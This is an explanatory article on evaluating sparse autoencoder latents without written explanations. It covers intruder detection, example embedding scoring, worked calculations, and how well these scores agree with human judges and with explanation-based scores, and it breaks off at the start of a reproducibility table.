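# Scoring sparse autoencoder latents without natural-language explanations

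## Sparse autoencoder latents and the case against scoring them through explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, called activations. The SAE recodes this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer list is called a latent. A latent fires (is nonzero) on only some tokens, and researchers hope those tokens have something in common that a person can recognise, such as being female pronouns or units of measurement.

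Sparse autoencoder latents are usually scored indirectly. One language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a sentence describing them, and a second model tests how well that sentence predicts where the latent fires. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, proposed leaving out the sentence and scoring the latent from its examples alone. The current version of their proposal is *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), a paper for the ICLR machine-learning conference. The conference programme lists it as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*. The paper offers two tests. In intruder detection, a judge picks the odd one out of five texts. Example embedding scoring measures whether a latent's texts lie close together in the vector space of a text-embedding model.

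### Why latents need a score

People turned to SAEs because single neurons are hard to read. Most neurons are "polysemantic", which means that they fire in several unrelated contexts. The common account of why is that a model's concepts correspond to weighted combinations of many neurons, and a neuron that contributes to a dozen combinations will fire whenever any one of them is present. An SAE searches for the combinations. In the type that Paulo and Belrose train, the recoding and the rebuilding are

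$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the model's activation vector, $z$ holds the latents, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Their SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, have about 32,000 latents each, of which 32 fire on a given token.

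That objective does not reward latents for having a clear meaning, so a latent can help with reconstruction and still fire on inputs that look unrelated to a reader. SAEs for large models can have millions of latents, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore want an automatic score, both to sort the readable latents from the rest and to tell whether one SAE design yields more readable latents than another.

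### From examples to a sentence to a number

Paulo and Belrose illustrate the standard procedure with a latent that fires on units of measurement. It is active in "2000 kg of steel were", "10 tons of wheat in" and "10 days since", but not in "The dog was walking in".

The first step is to run the model over a large body of text and keep short passages in which the latent fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens and passages of 32 tokens. Next, an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B in that paper) receives forty of these passages, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. Here it would write "units of measurement". Finally, a scorer model, which has the description but no access to the latent, tries to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages.

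The oldest form of that last step is simulation, which *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced for neurons. The scorer reads "2000 kg of steel were" and predicts an activation strength for each token. Given the right description, it should predict a high value for "kg" and roughly zero for the other tokens. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of simulation at $3,600 per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B, or $18,700 if the scorer has to answer token by token, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, their two main replacements.

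In detection, the scorer gets five passages at a time and labels each one as activating or not, without having to find the token responsible. It should label "10 tons of wheat in" as activating and the dog passage as not activating. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. Marking "kg" is correct, but marking "steel" is wrong even though the passage activates the latent.

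Both methods treat the description as a classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI's July 2024 blog post introducing the methods gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Simulation barely lowers the score of the broad description. Detection can lower it because it also tests passages where the latent is inactive, but only if some of those passages contain "stop", which randomly chosen text seldom does.

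### What a low score can mean

The measurement latent could score badly for several reasons. It may fire on unrelated inputs, or it may fire on units while the explainer described it as "numbers in technical writing". The description may also be fine and a weak scorer misapplied it. The score would look the same in each case, so Paulo and Belrose's main complaint is that explanation-based scoring mixes the quality of the latent with the quality of the explainer and scorer. Someone also has to decide how many examples the explainer sees and of which kind, how the prompt marks the active tokens, whether the model reasons step by step first, and whether it writes a phrase or a paragraph.

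Earlier data from Paulo and colleagues show how much one such setting, the choice of examples, can matter. They compared descriptions based on a latent's strongest examples with descriptions based on examples from its whole range. For one latent, the strongest examples led the explainer to write about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. That description scored 0.74 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. Examples from the whole range brought in "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For another latent, the same change lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54. The strongest examples gave a description about food and leftovers, while the wider sample gave a vague remark about prepositions and articles. The latents themselves did not change, and neither way of choosing examples worked better for both.

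A description's score also depends on the scoring task. The same description of one latent, as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to check that the marks fell on links, while the simulator had to predict which parts of a link would activate the latent. *FADE: Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that grades descriptions on four separate measures. It concludes that methods built on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

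Scoring latents without a written explanation removes only some of these sources of error. It eliminates the explainer and its settings, but a judge or an embedding model still has to do the scoring, and someone still has to choose the examples. The objection therefore supports a scoring process with fewer steps where errors can enter.

### Recognising without describing

Paulo and Belrose also reject the procedure's assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits in a short sentence. People can often sort things they would struggle to define. When OpenAI announced the neuron work of Bills and colleagues, it acknowledged that some neurons might behave in ways too complex to describe briefly, or represent concepts that humans have no words for. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later checked the explanations from that work in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations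 of Neurons* and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. They also asked whether natural language is a good medium for explaining neurons.

The ICLR paper replaces the assumption with a definition. A latent counts as interpretable when people "can distinguish activating from non-activating examples", even if they produce no explanation. The July 2025 preprint (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also required that a human "intuitively understand" the latent's meaning and use that understanding to tell the examples apart. Dropping this requirement has the advantage of making the definition match what a test can observe. But the new definition also admits a latent whose examples people sort correctly on a hunch or by some surface cue, with no idea what the activating examples have in common. It is debatable whether such a latent should still be called "interpretable".

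If natural-language descriptions fully captured latents, replacing the latents' activations with guesses based on the descriptions would barely change the model's behavior. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The paper used a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Given each latent's description and a passage, Llama 3 8B rated from zero to ten how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match the spread of the true activations, kept the 32 largest, and fed these back into Pythia. With every latent replaced, Pythia predicted text about as well as a version trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero worsened its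 predictions by about the same amount.

Most of the trouble comes from how rarely any one latent fires. Using the descriptions, Llama correctly ruled out about 80% of the inactive latents. Even if it had ruled out 99%, it would have switched on about 320 latents by mistake, ten times as many as should be active. In EleutherAI's companion experiment on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, predictions based on the descriptions ruled out 90% of inactive latents, when about 99.9% was needed, and identified fewer than half of the active ones. Switching from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised the share of active latents found only from 42% to 44%, so a weak scorer probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

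In the ICLR paper, Paulo and Belrose call the results of the rewriting attempt "mostly negative". The results are stronger evidence against the descriptions available at the time than against descriptions in general, and Paulo and Belrose concluded then that explanations needed more detail. They did not try giving Llama example passages instead of a sentence, so the experiment does not show whether examples would have worked better.

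### The case for keeping the sentence

An engineer can infer from a score of 90% that a latent has a recognisable pattern, but not that the pattern is units of measurement. Anyone who wants to find the latents to do with medicine, or to choose one to turn up or down to steer the model, needs a description in words. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Bills and colleagues describe converting every neuron explanation into a vector, clustering the vectors and having GPT-4 label each cluster, which they could not have done with scores alone.

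A natural-language description can also be refuted in a way that a score cannot. EleutherAI's 2024 post describes asking a model to write new passages that fit a description, then checking whether the latent fires on them. For a significant fraction of the 300 descriptions in the trial, it did not. This is useful evidence against those descriptions that a score could not have provided.

Some latents make sense only through their effects. The same post reports one in Pythia that fires often on function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern. It makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next, so it can be described as "promotes gendered pronouns". A judge who sees only the passages where it fires would presumably find no pattern and rate it uninterpretable.

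van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, take a middle position. They found that choices in the pipeline move explanation-based scores more than the design of the SAE does, and they would still keep the method, with stricter reporting, because no other approach to interpreting individual latents scales as well. Work on written explanations has continued in other forms too. Natural language autoencoders render a model's internal state as English and check the text by rebuilding the state from it. Yet *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence can pick out a state well enough to pass that check while conveying nothing about what the state does.

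A written explanation is mostly an extra source of error when comparing SAEs, so Paulo and Belrose have the stronger argument there. Searching or steering eventually requires explanations, though, and a score that doesn't use them can at most show which latents are worth explaining.

### Intrusion tests before SAEs

Researchers had met the same difficulty years earlier with topic models, statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the themes meant anything to people. They had no list of correct themes for comparison, so they used a task called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six and asked people to find the word that did not belong. Most people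 easily pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. The intruder has to be probable in another topic so that people can't spot it merely because it is a rare word.

Eight paid workers did each task, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. To the researchers' surprise, the correlated topic model, which in most cases predicted unseen documents best, produced the topics that scored worst. Similarly, an SAE with low reconstruction error may not have latents that make sense to people.

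Researchers later applied the task to sparse word embeddings, and vision researchers developed a similar one. Judy Borowski and colleagues in 2020, and Roland Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023, showed people two images and asked which one strongly activated a chosen part of an image-recognition network. Participants did not have to name what that part responded to. Paulo and Belrose modelled intruder detection on the word task and example embedding scoring on the two-image task. They say the project started with a conversation with David Klindt, who had worked with Zimmermann on automating the image test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, where a pattern may well have no ready name in English.

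## How intruder detection and example embedding scoring work

Intruder detection adapts the word intrusion task for topic models, using passages of text instead of words. The judge may be a person or a language model. Example embedding scoring replaces the judge with an embedding model.

### A trial of intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose take passages of 32 tokens from the SAE's training text. For a given latent, they sort the activating passages into deciles by how strongly the latent fires. Each trial combines four passages from a single decile with a fifth, the intruder, drawn from passages that activate other latents but not this one.

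In the four real examples, double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent fires. The intruder has no such tokens, so randomly chosen ones are marked instead, with the number set to the average in the real examples, rounded down. Without these marks, the judge could find the intruder by looking for the unmarked passage. The judge sees whole passages because many latents fire on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones.

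For the latent that fires on units of measurement, Paulo and Belrose give only fragments, such as "2 g of sand" and "10 days since". With invented text around the fragments, a full trial might look like this:

1. of the old bridge. By the end of the spring 2000 `<<kg>>` of steel were in place, and the crew had begun to paint the northern
2. refused to unload. The ship had brought 10 `<<tons>>` of wheat in sacks, along with 40 `<<gallons>>` of oil that nobody in the port had ordered
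3. because it was still raining. The dog was walking in `<<front>>` of her, pulling at the lead, and neither of them noticed that the gate at the end
4. the beaker. Add 2 `<<g>>` of sand, stir until the water turns cloudy, and leave the mixture to settle for 15 `<<minutes>>` before pouring it
5. no answer. It had been 10 `<<days>>` since the letter arrived, and she was starting to think that her brother had moved again without telling anyone

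The real examples have six marks between them, an average of 1.5, so the intruder gets one. The correct answer is 3.

A language model judge receives the passages as a numbered list and replies with a number. The prompt starts with a few solved trials built from synthetic examples (a "few-shot" prompt) to show the model the task. Each trial is a fresh conversation, so the model cannot learn about a latent from one trial to the next. Because people can learn this way, Paulo and Belrose mixed the latents at random when they took the test, so that trials for the same latent seldom came close together. They also hid the decile from themselves.

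A latent's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the ten deciles. Random guessing gives 20%. In many of the comparisons, the language models judged 100 trials per latent, so each latent's score has a standard error of up to five percentage points. A gap of three or four points between two latents therefore means little, although an average over hundreds of latents is much more precise.

### What the accuracy rewards

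A high score does not prove that a latent has a single meaning. Paulo and Belrose do not work out how a latent with two meanings would score, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose a latent fires equally often on units of measurement and on the names of rivers, and an ideal judge recognises any two passages of the same kind and picks the intruder at random from the passages that match no other. The result then depends on how the four real examples split between units and rivers.

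| Split of the four real examples | Probability | Passages that match no other | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1/8 | the intruder | 1 |
| 3–1 | 1/2 | the intruder and the odd real example | 1/2 |
| 2–2 | 3/8 | the intruder | 1 |

The expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The judge makes mistakes only when three of the four real examples share one meaning and the fourth has the other. This split is most likely when the two meanings are equally common, so a latent with two meanings scores at least 75% with this judge. If the latent fires on units 90% of the time and on rivers the other 10%, it scores 85%. Paulo and Belrose class scores of 80% or more as a very high degree of interpretability. The score falls to about 56% for three equally common meanings and 46% for four.

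Real judges will score below these figures when they overlook matches that the ideal judge would catch, but they may score above them if they notice that the intruder's marks fall on arbitrary words.

Drawing all four examples from one decile can hide a second meaning. If the latent fired strongly on units and weakly on rivers, trials from the upper deciles would contain only units, and trials from the lower deciles would contain only rivers. The ideal judge would then score 100%, because no trial would contain both meanings.

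The choice of intruder also makes the test easier than it might seem. Because 32 latents fire on every token, practically any passage activates some other latent. The intruder is therefore close to an arbitrary piece of text, and a judge with only a rough idea of the latent can reject it. In the trial above, a judge who had noticed only that the other passages contain numerals would choose correctly. The same judge would wrongly expect the latent to fire on "room 12", but the trials are unlikely to expose this mistake. Detection has a similar weakness when its non-activating passages are random. Intruder detection measures whether a latent's examples share something that ordinary text lacks, but it is a much weaker test of whether the judge could predict exactly where the latent fires.

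A low score is also ambiguous, because the judge may be unable to recognize a real pattern, or the pattern may not fit into 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expected their explanation pipeline, which uses equally short passages, to do badly on latents that depend on longer stretches of text. For example, a latent that fires on the second half of a legal contract might look random in short passages.

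### Example embedding scoring, step by step

Intruder detection needs a powerful language model to give meaningful scores, and it calls that model many times. At 100 trials per latent, scoring 1,000 latents takes 100,000 calls. Paulo and Belrose offer example embedding scoring as a faster alternative, since good embedding models can be quite small.

An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, ideally so that passages with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how similar the passages are. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

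For each latent, Paulo and Belrose embed a set $E^+$ of activating passages, all from the same decile, and an equally large set $E^-$ of random non-activating passages. They also embed one more passage of each sort, the "positive query" $q^+$, which activates the latent, and the "negative query" $q^-$, which does not. They then calculate how much closer each query is to its own set than to the other one. With $N$ passages in each set,

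$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right),$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q^-, e_i^-) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(q^-, e_i^+)\right),$$

where $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the members of the two sets and $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert \lVert b\rVert)$. Both numbers are positive when each query lies closer to its own kind.

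Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Let the activating set be $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the non-activating set $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the positive query $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the negative query $(-0.8, 0.6)$. All six vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product.

| | $(1, 0)$, activating | $(0.8, 0.6)$, activating | $(0, 1)$, non-activating | $(-0.6, 0.8)$, non-activating |
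|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive query | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Negative query | −0.80 | −0.28 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

This gives

$$\Delta_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.60 + 0.96) - (0.80 + 0.28)\big] = 0.24,$$

$$\Delta_- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.60 + 0.96) - (-0.80 - 0.28)\big] = 1.32.$$

Both queries are on the correct side, the positive one only just.

The final score is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive query ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Paulo and Belrose do not explain how they compute it from $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$. The natural reading is that they rank all the queries together by how much closer each lies to the activating set than to the non-activating set. That value is $\Delta_+$ for a positive query and $-\Delta_-$ for a negative one. In the example, the positive query gets 0.24 and the negative query gets −1.32, so they rank correctly.

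Suppose a second pair of queries gives $\Delta_+ = 0.5$ and $\Delta_- = -0.3$. The second negative query gets a value of 0.3, which is above the first positive query's 0.24 but below the second's 0.5. Three of the four positive-negative pairings are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Paulo and Belrose repeat the procedure with different sets and queries for each latent and average the results. A latent whose activating passages are scattered at random among the others should get about 0.5.

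When all the vectors have length 1, a query's value on the common scale is its dot product with the difference between the average activating vector and the average non-activating vector. In the example, that difference is $(1.2, -0.6)$, and its dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ is again 0.24. Example embedding scoring therefore amounts to drawing a line between the centres of the two sets and checking whether new activating passages fall further towards the activating end.

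A latent with two meanings can therefore still get a near-perfect score. For the latent that fires on units and rivers, suppose an embedding model gives all unit passages one direction, all river passages another, and every unrelated passage its own direction at right angles to the rest. A positive query about rivers then matches about half of the activating set, so its value is near 0.5, while a negative query gets 0. The ranking is correct unless the activating set contains no river passages. With nine activating passages the chance of that is 1 in 512, so the AUROC is almost exactly 1. The same latent lost 25 points under intruder detection. Real embeddings are noisier, and halving the margin leaves more room for mistakes, but example embedding scoring is probably still the worse of the two tests at detecting a second meaning.

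### Teaching an embedding model to read the marks

In the July 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a ready-made embedding model with 22 million parameters. It performed poorly, which they attributed to the marks. The embedding model receives passages with the same angle brackets as the judge does, but it was probably never trained to interpret them. Its vector describes the whole passage, whereas a latent often responds to one or two tokens. The passages about the bridge and the unanswered letter have almost nothing in common apart from the marked units, so an embedding model that ignores the marks is unlikely to place them close together.

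The ICLR version uses a larger model, stella_en_400M_v5, with about 400 million parameters, which Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned for the purpose. Size alone may not have helped much, since Paulo and colleagues had found no significant improvement from a 7-billion-parameter embedding model over a 400-million-parameter one in the earlier explanation-based form of embedding scoring, where the query was a written description of the latent. Fine-tuning, however, raised the correlation with human intruder scores from 0.42 to 0.78.

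For the training data, Paulo and Belrose went through the latents of a transcoder for Pythia 160M and kept those that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, until they had about 300. For each latent they put together 100 sets, each with nine activating passages, nine non-activating ones and a query of either sort, or roughly 30,000 sets in all. They trained stella with the multiple negatives ranking loss, which takes pairs consisting of a query and a matching passage. For a batch of $B$ pairs $(q_i, p_i)$, its usual form is

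$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(q_i, p_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\big(s\cos(q_i, p_j)\big)},$$

with $s$ a fixed scaling factor. The loss falls as each query moves closer to its own partner than to the other passages in the batch. If the partner shares only a marked unit with the query, the model can lower the loss only by paying attention to the marks. Paulo and Belrose note that this is not quite the task the model performs later, but consider it a reasonable approximation.

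The choice of training latents makes example embedding scoring depend indirectly on written explanations. Fuzzing and detection both start from a description, so stella learned which passages belong together from latents that a language model had already managed to describe. Scoring a new latent requires no explanation, but the score may still favour patterns that are easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose could have tested this by choosing the training latents with intruder detection instead, but they report no such comparison.

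### The SAEs and the code

Most of the results come from four SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on SmolLM2 135M, using 10 billion tokens from a reconstruction of that model's training text. These SAEs read the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. To see whether the tests carry over to other models, Paulo and Belrose added several publicly available SAEs and transcoders. Some of these read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

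| Model | Location | Type | Latents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | MLP output, layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 | TopK SAE | 32,000 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | residual stream, layer 20 | JumpReLU SAE | 32,000 | 57 on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, layers 17 and 19 | TopK SAE | 131,000 | 32 |
| Pythia 160M | MLP, layer 6 | TopK skip transcoder | 32,000 | 64 |

A JumpReLU SAE keeps every latent that exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. A skip transcoder is a transcoder with an added direct linear path from input to output. The Pythia transcoder is a less independent check on example embedding scoring than the other models, because stella's training latents came from another transcoder for the same layer of Pythia. Paulo and Belrose chose that other transcoder, which had 32 active latents instead of 64, because they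 were not going to evaluate it. However, two transcoders for the same layer may well learn some of the same patterns.

Both scorers are part of delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for automated interpretability. The library's guide, *Automated Interpretability*, recommends running the model over at least 10 million tokens and storing the activations. The constructor then cuts the text into passages, and the sampler divides these into one set for writing explanations and another for testing them. Users can also have the constructor look for "hard negatives", non-activating passages that are similar in meaning to the activating ones. The guide presents hard negatives as an aid to writing explanations, but using them as intruders would also make intruder detection harder, since a passage about room 12 could then appear among passages about kilograms and days.

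Paulo and Belrose do not state whether they centre each activating passage on the token where the latent fires most strongly, and neither does EleutherAI in the guide. Paulo and colleagues, in their earlier pipeline, let the firing tokens appear anywhere in the passages they gave the explainer. Centring would matter because the intruder's marks are placed at random. In the protein experiments of *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, combining centred examples with randomly placed marks would have let a rule based only on the marks find the intruder 80% of the time.

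## Agreement with people, other judges and explanation-based scores

Paulo and Belrose define interpretability by what people can do, so they treat human scores as the standard and trust a language model's scores only as far as those scores correlate with human ones. For the comparison, they took the intruder test themselves, then scored the same latents with language-model judges, example embedding scoring, fuzzing and detection.

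### How people scored

The human study covered 105 latents, about 26 from each of the four SmolLM2 SAEs, with 10 to 20 trials for a typical latent. The human judges found the intruder 64% of the time on average, compared with 20% by guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Most of the latents therefore had a pattern that these judges could use without a description.

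Unlike the paid workers in Chang and colleagues' study, Paulo and Belrose had designed the test themselves. They had also worked with SAE latents before and knew how the intruders were marked. The two fractions may be out of date, because Paulo and Belrose reported the same ones in the July 2025 preprint, for 56 latents with a mean of 65%.

The score of any single latent is very uncertain. If a judge's true accuracy on a latent is 65%, the standard error after 15 trials is

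$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{15}} \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 percentage points. A latent with a true accuracy of 70% has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring above 80%. A latent on which the judge can only guess has about a one-in-six chance of scoring above 30%. The overall mean is much firmer, with a standard error of perhaps two or three points.

This noise also limits how closely any other score can match the human ones. Paulo and Belrose do not report how widely the human scores vary, but the fractions above suggest a standard deviation of about 25 points. In that case, chance variation in the trials accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the human scores at only about 0.9.

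### Language models as judges

Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.83 at 50 trials per latent. Paulo and Belrose also report Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves, for five models at 100 trials per latent.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
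| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

Claude's result is close to the ceiling of about 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so most of its answers were probably guesses. The choice among the four stronger models matters less, since most of their pairwise correlations are between 0.85 and 0.90.

A few of these figures are doubtful. The correlation between two judges should be the same whichever comes first, but the table in the ICLR paper has 0.89 for Llama 3.1 70B with QwQ and 0.80 for QwQ with Llama 3.1 70B. Claude's correlation with people is 0.83 in one place and 0.84 in another. The number of latents is 56 in the caption and 105 in the text. Some of the mismatched entries equal those in the preprint, so Paulo and Belrose probably updated only part of the table.

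The models mostly scored latents lower than people did. Paulo and Belrose see this as a good sign because it suggests the models were not finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. That is a fair interpretation for these models, but a stronger judge might find such patterns. Part of the gap may also be because people remembered latents from earlier trials, even though the order was random.

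Paulo and Belrose also compared two people on 40 latents, with three to five trials each, and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other. The correlation between the two people is surprisingly high for so few trials. With four trials per latent, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 24 points. If these latents varied as much as those in the main study, two equally good judges who answered separate trials would correlate at only about 0.5. Perhaps both people answered the same trials, so an easy or confusing set of passages moved both scores together. Or the 40 latents may have split more sharply into clear and hopeless cases than those in the main study. Paulo and Belrose do not give enough detail to tell, so 0.87 is weak evidence that two people would rank latents alike on fresh examples.

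### Fuzzing matches people about as well

Paulo and Belrose note that Claude's 0.83 agreement with people is higher than that of earlier scores. In the earlier work, Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted passages of text. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that the people in that study were not doing the same task as the scorer. They were also judging explanations, whereas the intruder test judges latents.

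A fairer comparison uses one set of human intruder scores for every method. The ICLR paper has these Pearson correlations, shown here next to those in the preprint:

| Method | ICLR paper | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding scoring, fine-tuned | 0.78 | not tested |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Example embedding scoring, not fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.48 |

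Intruder detection had a clear lead over fuzzing in the preprint, but that lead is gone in the ICLR paper. With 105 latents, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.68 to 0.84, so the top three methods are practically tied. Fuzzing ranks latents about as well as the two new tests, even though it depends on a written explanation.

The tie depends partly on the judge. Paulo and Belrose do not name the model behind the 0.75, but it is probably Llama 3.1 70B, whose correlation with people is 0.76 in their comparison of judges. The preprint's 0.84 matches Claude's correlation in the same comparison. With Claude as the judge, intruder detection would still be ahead of fuzzing, 0.83 to 0.77, although 105 latents are too few to be sure that such a small gap is real.

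The ICLR paper contains leftover text here too. The caption of the main comparison table gives 105 latents, while the caption of a longer version in the appendix gives 112, even though every cell the two tables share has the same value. In the conclusion, Paulo and Belrose still write that example embedding scoring tracks human scores less well than language-model judges do. That sentence is unchanged from the preprint, where the figures were 0.48 for embedding scoring and 0.84 for the judges. It contradicts the new figures of 0.78 and 0.75, which they discuss correctly earlier in the paper.

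Paulo and Belrose repeated the comparison, without human judges, on 50 latents from the Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B and 230 from the Pythia 160M transcoder.

| Pair of methods | SmolLM2 | Gemma 2 9B | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and fuzzing | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Embedding and intruder detection | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing and intruder detection | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Detection and fuzzing | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
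| Detection and intruder detection | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Detection and embedding | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Fuzzing, intruder detection and fine-tuned embedding scores agree well with one another on all three models, and detection agrees less with each of them. The embedding model agrees least with the other methods on Pythia, so its training on another Pythia transcoder does not seem to have inflated the results there. Without human scores, however, these results cannot show whether the three methods agree with people equally well on larger models.

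### Marks may matter more than explanations

The methods differ in whether they use an explanation and in whether the scorer can tell which tokens made the latent fire. Sorting the correlations with human scores by both properties gives the following:

| | Scorer can use the marks | Scorer cannot use the marks |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | fuzzing, 0.77 | detection, 0.48 |
| Without an explanation | intruder detection, 0.75; fine-tuned embedding, 0.78 | embedding without fine-tuning, 0.42 |

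Removing the explanation changes the correlations little within either column, but they are about 0.3 higher in the left column than in the right. Seeing the marked tokens may therefore matter more than removing the explanation. Paulo and Belrose did not set out to test this, so it is an inference from the correlations.

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that shows why the marks could make such a difference. It fires on verbs in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento", and the explainer said it fires on verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could check that the marks fell on suitable verbs, but only 0.43 on detection. Such verbs occur in a great deal of text, so without marks the scorer rejected passages where the latent fired and accepted others where it did not.

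The effect of fine-tuning also fits this account. It lowered the embedding scores' correlation with detection from 0.60 to 0.52 and raised their correlation with fuzzing from 0.50 to 0.87. The training latents had all passed both fuzzing and detection, so the choice of latents could have raised the correlation with either method. Only the correlation with fuzzing rose, which suggests that the embedding model learned to use the marks. But some of the agreement could still come from training on latents that do well on fuzzing, so the 0.87 should not count as independent support for either method.

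The comparison also calls for caution because the human judges saw the marks, so they and any method that uses the marks had information that detection lacks. Running the intruder test without marks, for both people and models, would help separate the effect of the marks from that of the test itself, and detection might then look considerably better.

### Would the same latent get the same score again?

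If fuzzing agrees with people as well as intruder detection does, the case for leaving out explanations depends more on how repeatable the scores are. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured this for explanation-based scores. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with up to 267 latents per experiment. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

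$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across repeated runs. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score. Van der Ben and colleagues call values above 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

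They changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, paraphrased each explanation three times, and switched the corpus between the Pile (a general mix of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. They also drew five random samples of ten passages from the 100 on which the latent fired most strongly. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that express the described concept. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

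| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
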